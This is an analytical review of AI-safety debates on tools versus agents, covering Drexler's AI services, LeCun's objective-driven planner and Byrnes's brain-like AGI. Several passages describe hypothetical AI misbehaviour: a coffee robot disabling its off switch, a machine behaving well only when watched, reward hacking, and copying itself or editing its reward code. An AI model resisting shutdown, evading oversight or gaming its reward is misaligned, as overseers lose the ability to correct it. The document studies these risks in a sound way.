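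In some fields, human reviewers eventually cause mistakes instead of preventing them. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which each player is a human with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the human chose among them. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings for the programs. But chess is unusually well suited to removing people, because its rules never change and the programs' goal is exactly what the players want.

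YouTube is closer to the commercial world that concerned Gwern. It had used a system that predicted which video a person would watch next, and replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", and said that it could lead users toward "a different state". The example shows a company gaining by replacing a predictor with something more like an agent, one that influenced its users more. It doesn't show how much a company loses by keeping human review, because people had not been approving each recommendation before the change.

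Gwern even doubted that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, was still one. Drivers follow its directions, and Google collects data on the resulting traffic and on how drivers use the service. Gwern assumed that Google constantly tests variations on its users and keeps those that increase usage. If so, the product as a whole is selected for its effects on people, even though its route-finding component still only computes routes. A design can therefore gradually become more like an agent without any engineer deciding to build one.

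Gwern conceded that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

Gwern's technical claim begins with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do, and it can do better where other actions help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also doesn't show how much better the agent would be, or whether it would be better at all.

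To show that the advantage is real, Gwern collected examples from machine learning in which letting a system choose something improved its performance.

| What the system chooses | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | Attention mechanisms in translation and image recognition | Some parts matter more than others, and a network that focuses on them is more accurate |
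| How long to compute | Networks that take more steps on harder inputs | A network can reach the same accuracy with less computing |
| What to store and look up | Networks with an external memory | A network can build and consult a database for each problem |
| A whole output | Training on the quality of a complete translation or summary | Picking one likely word after another misses qualities of the whole text |
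| How training proceeds | Learned choices of training examples and of how far to adjust the network | Training is itself a series of decisions that a system can improve |
| Which new data to request | Active learning | A few informative examples can replace many random ones |
| How to build a network | Automated search for network designs | Search can find better designs than people write by hand |
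| What to do in an environment | Programs that play Go and Atari games | Acting produces experience that no existing dataset contains |

Active learning has the clearest mathematics. Suppose a program must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every number above it is labelled "yes" and every number below it "no". If the program receives labels for random numbers, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose which numbers to have labelled, it requests the label for the midpoint, discards the half that can't contain the cut-off, and repeats. Ten labels are enough, because ten halvings reduce the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length.

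The Go program AlphaGo is an example of what acting adds to prediction. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then improved from professional level to well above any human by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that no human game had reached. Gwern points out that a program trained only on human games can also fail badly when an opponent plays a strategy so poor that no human has tried it, because the program has never seen the right response. In that respect, a pure predictor may be less safe than an agent.

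These examples support the claim that choosing helps, but most of the choices are not the kind that make agents dangerous. An attention mechanism gives some words in a sentence more weight than others. It doesn't select the weights for their effects on the outside world, and it couldn't affect the world much if it did. A program that chooses which number to have labeled is only a little closer to an agent. Gwern anticipates this objection, arguing that there is no hard boundary between a program and its surroundings, only many layers, and that a program becomes more capable as it controls more of them. But a rule could still allow a system to control the inner layers and not the outer ones. Only the examples in the last row would count against such a rule, and in Go and Atari the environment is a game inside a computer.

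### Services instead of an agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, used some of the same experiments to support the opposite conclusion. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites the automated search for network designs as an early step in automating AI research. Gwern saw networks taking on more of the work of agents, while Drexler saw one program building another. The program that searches doesn't have to be the one people use, and neither has to rewrite itself.

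Drexler called his model comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is a superb translation system, which might need extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but would use it only to translate a text, and then its task would be over. Planning to seize resources would not improve the translation, so training the system hard for quality and efficiency would tend to remove any such planning.

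General ability would come from the whole collection of services, because some of them would develop new ones. If a customer wanted something that no existing service could do, development services would interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, then build, test and monitor the new service. Drexler expected advances in AI to gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. AI could then improve AI faster and faster without any single agent at the centre.

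A draft paper from MIRI had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answered that nobody needs to give the whole task to one machine. Separate systems could model cells, plan experiments, compare proposals and write up results. Doctors, regulators and funders would still decide what to try on patients, as the law already requires.

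Drexler also answered the economic claim. He distinguished taking part in a process, which can delay it, from setting its objectives and monitoring it, which people can do from outside. He accepted that machines would take over fast decisions such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But he saw little reason to let them choose strategies, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In the earlier example, a person who spends an hour approving a policy for the next 600 decisions doesn't slow the system down. However, that person hasn't checked any of those decisions, so their safety depends on how well the service was built.

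To keep advice from being manipulative, Drexler proposed that designers score it by what would happen if the client followed it, much like the imagined obedient user in the tool debate. A plan worth 10 if followed and 0 if rejected would then score 10 whether the client was 20 or 90 per cent likely to accept it. If designers scored it by what actually happens, its expected score would rise from 2 to 9 as the client became easier to persuade, which would reward manipulation. Yet he admitted that competition for customers may also lead developers to favour advice that people like over advice that helps them.

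Drexler thought that services able to build anything could also build a dangerous agent, and that people would probably do so "unless actively prevented", because many of them dream of it. He hoped that by then the world would have superintelligent services for security and planning that could contain any agents that appeared. Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that Drexler assumes somebody will eventually build a self-improving agent, "if only for the lulz".

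This weakens Drexler's claim that agents would offer little extra value. His services include building agents, so almost anything an agent could do counts as something services could do. The collection is therefore comprehensive partly by definition, and we can't infer from that definition whether a company would do better with separate services or with one agent that those services had built.

### Ngo's dilemma and Shah's forecast

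Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, replied in January 2019 with *Comments on CAIS*. He summed up his objection as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide among separate services. While writing it, he had to keep in mind a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on much of what he knew. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. A system might still contain parts, but he expected parts a machine had learned for itself to work better than parts people had specified or could understand. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so merging services that need similar abilities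 would probably save effort.

Ngo also expected people to lose the role Drexler had reserved for them. If a chief executive can't improve on a machine's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep one. It might then join its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than others. They disagreed about how likely companies were to do it.

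Ngo was close to Drexler on other points. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He also thought that superintelligent services were significantly less likely than superintelligent agents to cause an existential catastrophe, but he still wanted researchers to concentrate on agents. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth (5 percentage points) prevents more expected harm than cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths (4.5 points).

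The safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar forecast from the history of deep learning in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his summary of the report for LessWrong. In computer vision and language processing, people had first built systems from separate parts, but systems trained as a whole, from raw input to final output, had then beaten them. Shah therefore expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Drexler answered by email that the efficiency of agents was an illusion. He argued that an agent would need all the same internal machinery, and that people thought it simple only because they imagined the machinery hidden in a box.

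Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, thought the danger would come sooner. He asked why someone wouldn't make an agent by "cobbling together a bunch of AI services" as soon as those services existed. Someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and connect both to the internet. That would leave no quiet period for preparing the defences Drexler was counting on. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call this an agent of the dangerous kind, because nobody had trained the whole system to pursue one lasting goal, and people could still inspect each plan. But Dai had imagined a builder in a hurry who removed the part that made plans readable.

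Dai also asked why a bounded planning service, told to cure cancer, couldn't produce a plan that involved human extinction. Shah admitted being wrong about this. The service might not seek power, but its plan could involve seeking power, as Armstrong had argued about tools. Shah felt the problem was easier to deal with in a plan than in an agent, but couldn't say why.

After exchanging emails with Drexler, Shah treated whether advanced systems would be modular as a separate question from whether an undivided system would pursue long-term goals. Shah still expected undivided systems to outcompete modular ones, but thought it reasonable to predict that the undivided systems would be specialised for bounded tasks. If so, Drexler could be wrong that modular systems would prevail and still be right that advanced AI needn't be the classic dangerous agent.

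### When the safe design loses

A design can be safe and still lose to a more dangerous rival. If Gwern and Ngo are right about competition, that is a good reason to doubt that services or tools will protect the world, but it isn't evidence that they would harm anyone. Some critics had therefore moved from arguing that a tool would be dangerous to arguing that people would abandon it, a claim that needs evidence about costs and customers. The move was reasonable, but it doesn't answer someone who offers a tool only as a counterexample to the claim that every advanced AI would be dangerous.

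It also changes the remedy. Suppose each bad decision in the earlier example costs society 20 units, but the company responsible pays only 5. The company earns 240 units an hour with an agent and about 28 with a reviewed tool, so it chooses the agent. Counting all the damage, society loses 660 units an hour when the company uses the agent. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would help, and so would one that required human review, provided the company couldn't move to a country without such a law. Redesigning the tool might not help, because it already works.

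Drexler accepted part of this. He wrote that people would probably build dangerous agents unless somebody prevented it, conceding that the appeal of services would not be enough to stop them. In Ngo's summary of his view, services would make prevention much easier by improving coordination and surveillance, if governments had the political will. Drexler did not accept that competition would force leaders to hand over strategic decisions, and expected them to keep their authority because they would want to. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an overview of his more recent work, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has left underexplored.

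Ngo thought it unwise to rely on global coordination, because it is difficult and people are generally bad at it. The difficulty depends partly on how much better agents are than reviewed tools. Many companies might accept a rule against agents that were only 5 per cent more productive. But if an agent could make 20 times as many decisions, as in the example, every company and army that obeyed the rule would have a strong reason to suspect that its rivals were breaking it.

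## LeCun's objective-driven AI, 2019 to 2026

Karnofsky and Drexler both hoped to get the benefits of advanced AI without building a powerful agent. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, saw no need to avoid agents, because he thought people could control them through their objectives. He defended this position in 2019 without proposing a particular design. He published one in 2022, so readers can check his earlier answers against it.

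### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, and the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) records the argument that followed.

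Stuart Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot any hatred or survival instinct.

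LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, since he thought nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to neutralise it. He expected the second machine to win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

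Zador doubted that pressing the button was the best policy. He argued that attacking people would be risky for any robot that was not omnipotent, because they might retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could switch off.

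Russell's example refutes the idea that a machine must have a built-in drive for power before it will act against people. But it doesn't show that a real robot would act against them, because he attached no penalty to pressing the button. LeCun's reply doesn't contradict Omohundro, who had made an exception for drives that designers explicitly counteract. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to write good safeguards.

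The best evidence on that question came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. He mentioned that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his case, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found it unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, much as legislators amend laws. The episode supports part of each position, since competent engineers do deploy bad objectives, and they can correct them in a system that doesn't resist correction.

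Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, tried to find where the two sides differed. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the objectives, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He agreed with LeCun that people have more control over a machine's objective than over a human's. But he worried that as machines and companies become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to react. LeCun's comparison with legislation does not resolve this worry, because people can amend a law after it causes damage only if they survive the damage.

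Alex Turner, whose theorem on power-seeking appeared later that year, did not think people had significantly changed their minds. He also thought they should instead have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a particular environment and beliefs about which objectives the machine might have.

### A planner with built-in discomfort

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a design for an autonomous machine. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the architecture, which has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state will change if the machine takes a given action. The cost module turns each state into a number, with lower numbers better, and the actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. A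 short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the machine's immediate "discomfort". LeCun suggested it might include equivalents of pain and hunger, a drive to explore, and pleasure at seeing joy in nearby humans. The second part, a trainable critic, learns from remembered episodes to estimate future intrinsic cost, so the machine can judge a situation without simulating everything that might follow.

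If s₀ is the current state and a₀ the first action, the world model predicts the next state as s₁ = Pred(s₀, a₀), then applies the same step again to get s₂, and so on. The actor picks the sequence of actions that minimises

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

where C is the cost of a state and T is how many steps ahead the machine looks. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to keep it safe. He noted that the procedure is identical to model predictive control, an established method in engineering.

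Suppose a robot has ten moments to bring someone coffee, and each moment without the coffee adds a penalty of 1. A visitor is standing in the way. The guardrail adds a penalty of 4 to any plan in which the robot bumps into a person.

| Plan | Cost of the delay | Cost with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight across and bump into the visitor | 3 | 7 |
| Go around the visitor | 5 | 5 |
| Stay put | 10 | 10 |

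The guardrail makes the robot go around instead of straight across, even though nobody trained it on examples of visitors. One attraction of the design is that a single added term can change the robot's behaviour in situations it has never encountered.

The result depends on the size of the guardrail term. If the guardrail added only 1, going straight across would have a total cost of 4 and the robot would still bump into the visitor. If furniture blocked the way around, a guardrail of 4 would also fail, because bumping into the visitor would have a total cost of 7 and staying put a cost of 10. A designer can avoid this by ruling out collisions completely instead of adding a cost for them, but then the robot will sometimes do nothing.

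Russell's problem reappears in the same example. Suppose somebody will, with probability p, switch the robot off on its way around the visitor, in which case the coffee never arrives and the cost is 10. The expected cost of going around is then 5 + 5p. Disabling the switch first takes one extra moment, so that plan costs 6, and the robot chooses it whenever p is greater than one in five. If disabling the switch cost nothing, as in Russell's version, any p above zero would be enough. If it risked retaliation, as Zador expected, the threshold would be higher. The guardrail against collisions makes no difference. A second guardrail that adds 5 for disabling the switch would solve the problem, provided the designer thought of it and the robot found no other way to stop people from reaching the switch.

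In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hard-wired ones. His evidence was the orangutan, a solitary animal that does not try to dominate others. Subgoals are not weaker in his planner, which compares the totals for different plans and would disable its off switch if doing so lowered the total.

Two more of his 2019 answers fit the 2022 design badly. He had said that a robot stops caring about survival when its task is done, but the machine in the paper is designed to minimise its intrinsic cost over the long run, and drives such as hunger and curiosity are never permanently satisfied. He had also said that people must be able to update an objective whenever bad effects emerge. The paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor external modification can make the machine drift towards bad behaviour, but this also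 prevents people from correcting a bad term in the cost. Engineers could presumably install a better cost module in the next version of the machine, provided the current version didn't stop them.

### What would go into the cost?

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives, accepted most of the architecture and asked what code belonged in the intrinsic cost. His essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) begins with the drives LeCun had listed. A machine that dislikes a low battery and expects that people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by first charming the people who look after it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to want control over its situation.

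Byrnes argued that removing those three drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all, and even a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to acquire resources. He also argued that treating the machine well would not be enough. Sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and kindness doesn't reliably make them kind in return. A machine that cooperates only as a means to an end will stop cooperating when the situation changes.

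LeCun's answer to this was presumably the social drives, such as pleasure in human company and distress at human pain. He had described them in only a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each moment from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether those people are joyful, whether they are praising the robot, and whether anybody is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

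Byrnes then imagined a machine that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they are delirious and keep thanking it for the drip. The network might give this a nearly perfect score, because the people are in the machine's company, seem joyful and full of praise, and are not in pain. Loosemore had called a nearly identical scenario incoherent in 2014, but here a frozen network sets the score, so the machine's understanding of what people want doesn't change the score. Byrnes allowed that the machine might not do this, noting that he himself wasn't trying to get heroin, however good it might feel. But he argued that LeCun had given no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't.

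Both learned parts of the cost module have to generalise. The frozen network must score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike any that the machine has tried. This is harder than ordinary generalisation because the actor searches for low scores, so it will find bad plans that the module wrongly scores too low. Suppose the critic correctly rejects 99 out of 100 harmful plans but rates the last one better than every harmless plan. The machine will choose that harmful plan every time, even though the critic is 99 per cent accurate on harmful plans.

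In Byrnes's milder example, a machine likes watching films of happy people. While editing its own films, it discovers that the frozen network wrongly gives enormous scores to certain strange textures, and it plays them on a loop. This seems harmless until the machine realises that somebody may turn the film off, which gives it a reason to stop them.

Bengio had made a related point in 2019, after LeCun suggested that people could use powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real data from another network's output. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed one doesn't work. Byrnes's frozen network is a fixed judge of this kind.

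A reader of the essay objected that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's interpretation of events, not from raw video. Byrnes thought this might help the network generalise but could make the ratings harder to collect. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of these facts the machine's internal state represents, and people can't easily read that state. He also noticed a conflict in the design between the world model, whose internal representations change as it learns, and the cost module that reads them, which is supposed to stay fixed. A term in the cost module that once responded to human pain could come to respond to something else without anybody altering it.

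Byrnes anticipated the reply that every part of a vision paper is vague, and answered that motives are a special case. If somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and put off the question of whether it would care about humans, he thought people should halt the project until they had an answer. Otherwise researchers might learn how to build a capable, callous machine years before they learned how to build a kind one. This is persuasive if work on the other modules would soon produce such a machine, but less so if that is decades away, because researchers may learn a good deal about motives from weaker versions in the meantime.

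He invited LeCun to correct his guesses and asked him to say plainly whether the problem was worth working on. LeCun doesn't seem to have published a reply. Some readers speculated about LeCun's emotional reasons for dismissing the subject, but such speculation doesn't help in deciding whether LeCun was right.

### Reading the plan before it runs

Ivan Vendrov had read the paper more favourably in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, which he posted on LessWrong in July 2022. The machine plans explicitly, using a world model that only predicts. If people learned to interpret the states in that model, Vendrov argued, they could see what the machine planned to do and check for catastrophes before it acted. He did not think this alone made the machine safe. Much would depend on how much power people gave it and how carefully they checked its plans.

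Byrnes agreed with part of this. In the discussion under his essay, he said that a designer of this kind of machine can at least assume that the world model and the critic are separate structures, each with a known role and a known place in memory. Knowing where to find the machine's plan would help the designer, but the plan might still be unreadable, because each structure might be a trillion numbers that no one can interpret.

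Roman Leventov suggested adding to LeCun's design separate networks trained to translate the world model's states into text that people can understand, and a module he called an "altruism controller". He had no method for training the translation networks alongside the critic, but didn't consider this an insurmountable engineering problem. In a longer article that May, he proposed training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. LeCun might object to this, since he regards language models as a dead end.

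Leventov also proposed a way to reconcile a fixed cost module with a changing world model. He treated immutability as a matter of degree, since engineers can always change a "fixed" module between versions. The world model could learn slowly enough for the translators, the critic and people's own understanding to keep up. He suggested that the model's most abstract levels might change little over any five-year period.

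That would make the machine easier to supervise but much harder to sell, because a rival that updated its whole world model every month would learn about new technologies and new ways to make money years before Leventov's version did. Ngo had predicted the same tradeoff between safety and competitiveness for Drexler's services.

### By design, or by trial and error

LeCun had long held that detailed questions about controlling autonomous machines were premature. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that asking how to design their objectives was a little too abstract until somebody had an idea for a complete autonomous system. He told Bengio in the Facebook debate that they were arguing about the sex of angels until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design".

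Russell answered that people can see that a badly chosen objective will cause trouble without knowing how a future machine will achieve it. He seems right about the general danger, but LeCun's position on remedies was reasonable, because engineers can't say much about how to make a machine safe before anyone has sketched its design.

By 2022, however, LeCun had sketched a design, so by his own standard the question was no longer premature when Byrnes asked it. LeCun was also making claims about safety that depend on the answer. In the 2024 lecture, he promised systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and said guardrails could make them "safe by construction". Near the end he asked how to solve the alignment problem, and answered, "Through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems".

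These statements could both be true if the architecture guarantees only that the machine minimises whatever cost its makers give it, and the makers find a good cost by trial and error. The machine's safety would then depend on the trials. But in that case "safe by construction" is an overstatement, because a machine can follow its objective exactly and still be unsafe, as Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser does.

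The guarantee is weaker still if the world model makes mistakes, because guardrails apply to predicted states. If the robot in the earlier example wrongly predicts that the visitor will step aside, going straight across appears to cost 3, and the robot hits the visitor even though its plan satisfied the guardrail. LeCun's list of unsolved problems included planning with inaccurate world models, preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, and learning the cost module itself. One partial remedy in the lecture is to sample several possible futures and plan for the worst of them, which would help when the model's predictions reflect its uncertainty.

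In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that when a system can't predict the result of an action, it should take the action and see what happens, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. Exploring what it can't predict will help a machine learn faster, but avoiding it will be safer. Someone has to decide whether the machine's objective favors exploration or caution, and if its actions can have larger consequences than a baby's, this may be the most important decision in the design.

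### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years. According to The Decoder, he planned to pursue "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at a new company, with a research partnership that gave Meta no control over its content. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's decision to focus on large language models had contributed to his departure. His new company, AMI Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion.

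By then parts of the design were working. An attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), describe a talk by Mahmoud Assran of Meta about V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. It predicts abstract representations of a scene and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact pixels of the next frame. To plan, it samples many possible actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. A robot arm using it could reach a target pose to within about 4 centimetres in a laboratory it had never seen, and each decision took about 16 seconds to compute. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps.

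This is LeCun's planning rule in a real machine, with a task objective and a learned world model. It is good evidence that the approach can work for robots. There is less evidence about safety, and one result is slightly worrying. The model was good at predicting that hidden objects would still exist but less good at predicting collisions, which a machine must do for a guardrail against hitting people to work.

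At the same workshop, on 5 February 2026, LeCun said that guardrails imposed while the machine plans "cannot be circumvented", whereas some prompt can always defeat a language model's fine-tuning. He is probably right that no user could persuade such a machine to ignore a hard-wired guardrail. But the machine can get around a guardrail without a user's help if its world model fails to predict that an action will do harm. Shuran Song, who spoke earlier that day about a different kind of world model, said that its simulated robots sometimes behaved quite unlike real ones because video doesn't capture friction and force well. When Song's team rewarded a robot separately for each stage of a task, the robot got stuck collecting the reward for the first stage.

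Neither the 2024 lecture nor the notes on the 2026 talk gives an example of a guardrail that would keep a general-purpose machine safe, or a test of one. LeCun told Manyika that an advance nobody has published isn't research, because without outside criticism "you can fool yourself". His claim about guardrails should be held to the same standard. For an industrial robot, a team could publish a cost module and a world model, and let outsiders search for plans that satisfy the guardrail in simulation but break it in reality. That would be much more informative than another analogy with brakes, though it wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

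The case for the design also depends on language models reaching a limit. In 2024 LeCun said they were not good at reasoning, planning or mathematics. That now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. The Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown pointed out in a debate with him that language models could already solve Olympiad problems absent from their training data. LeCun still argued at Davos in January 2026 that nobody could build agents that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience there in April that human-like intelligence would need a new approach. He may be right about robots. But if companies can build very capable agents out of language models, a safer design has to win customers away from those agents.

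### Should an AI have goals?

Bengio's views changed much more than LeCun's. In 2019 he took a position between LeCun's and Russell's, and dismissed the Terminator scenario as ridiculous. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had been hiding behind the belief that dangerous AI was very far off. He had read Russell's book and heard the arguments from a student, but he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about that work. The release of ChatGPT and fear for his children changed his mind. He now called even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

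Bengio proposed a predictor with no goal for what happens next. After he presented the idea at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun published a post rejecting its premise. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the post. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," LeCun wrote. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the opposite approach, building systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

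"Objective" can mean a training objective, such as making accurate predictions, or a goal that a system pursues when people use it. A system can be useful with only the first. A weather model, for example, predicts the weather without trying to change it. LeCun drew this distinction himself in 2019. To show that existing AI systems weren't dangerous, he told Russell that they were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out their tasks with no regard to it. If he meant in 2026 that a useful system needs a training objective, Bengio has no reason to disagree. If he meant that it needs a goal in the world, his earlier description of existing systems is a counterexample.

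LeCun's complaint applies more strongly to a predictor that people want to use as an agent, because someone then has to supply goals, which again raises the question of which goals are safe. Bengio accepts that people want agents. He told Wiblin that he could have explained his proposal better, and that an honest predictor could become the basis of an agent. People would ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly.

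That agent would look much like LeCun's planner, with its world model, task objective and guardrails. Bengio works mostly on making the predictions honest, so that the system's safety rating for a plan matches its actual estimate. LeCun relies on the planner being unable to act against its cost function. Both would still have to write down the safety goal.

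## Brain-like AGI and undisclosed designs, 2018 to 2026

LeCun's planner would have hard-wired equivalents of hunger and pain. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Palm and the brain-research company Numenta, thought an intelligent machine could do without them. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns a model of the world, while fear, hunger and ambition come from older parts of the brain. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore have the model but not the drives. He compared such a model to a map, which shows the way to a town but has no goals of its own.

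Hawkins accepted that a useful machine would need goals, but he expected its designers to supply them and didn't think others would appear by themselves. He argued that a machine could pursue a harmful goal to the end only if it ignored all requests after accepting one and controlled enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it, and he thought both were unlikely.

A machine is more likely to ignore later requests than it might seem. Omohundro's argument for goal protection implies that a machine will agree to drop its goal only if its designers have already given it the goal of doing whatever people ask next.

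### The learning part and the steering part

Steven Byrnes accepts much of this anatomy but draws the opposite conclusion. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his model of the brain as two interacting systems. The learning part, which in people includes the cortex, starts out like a neural network with random settings and changes with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what the learning part learns. For example, it makes eating pleasant when a person is hungry and makes injuries hurt.

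Hawkins's machine would have a learning part and no steering part. Byrnes replies that a useful system needs some source of motivation. A machine meant to invent a drug has to choose what to study, which ideas to pursue and when to give up, so it needs some way to rank its options. Whatever engineers add to do this is a steering part, and they have to design it. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) suggests that without strong optimisation a brain-like machine would do nothing "beyond writhing around". Hawkins may be right that the goal is easy to write for a car that only has to follow a route, but it is much harder to write for a machine that has to run a company.

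Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a kind of reinforcement learning that works much like LeCun's planner, except that its learned critic estimates rewards instead of costs. After the machine acts, the steering part issues the real reward, and the critic moves its estimate towards that reward. Suppose ice cream brings a reward of 10, the critic initially values joining the queue at 0, and each visit closes half the gap. The value rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The machine becomes motivated to join the queue, although its reward code doesn't mention queues.

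In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines someone with no social drives watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The onlooker learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but these facts are a reason to queue only for someone who already wants ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this, since people can understand feelings without caring about them, as hunters do when they think about what their prey wants. Most people react differently because innate drives make them care how others feel and whether they fit in.

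Suppose pushing past Ahmed is worth 10 to the machine and queueing is worth 8, because waiting subtracts 2. Engineers add a penalty of 5 whenever a supervisor sees the machine push somebody. If a supervisor is always watching, pushing is worth only 5 and the machine waits. If the chance of being seen is 20 per cent, pushing is worth 9 and the machine pushes. It will push whenever that chance is below 40 per cent, so it has a reason to look for places where nobody is watching.

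Byrnes's main objection to rewards that depend only on what a machine visibly does is that they can't distinguish a machine that avoids bad acts from one that avoids getting caught. He expects training to produce the second. He also expects the machine to take its reward code literally, like a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. As in LeCun's design, the critic may also overrate an untried plan. The real reward usually corrects the mistake afterwards, but the correction comes too late if the machine has already copied itself onto other computers or edited its own reward code.

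Byrnes thinks human compassion comes from rewards that depend partly on what a person is thinking. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes an "Approval Reward", which acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. A person receiving this reward feels good when the other person seems to feel good, and therefore wants to be liked. He guesses that the innate basis of compassion and norm-following is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code. Nobody has written this code, and he is trying to work out what it would be.

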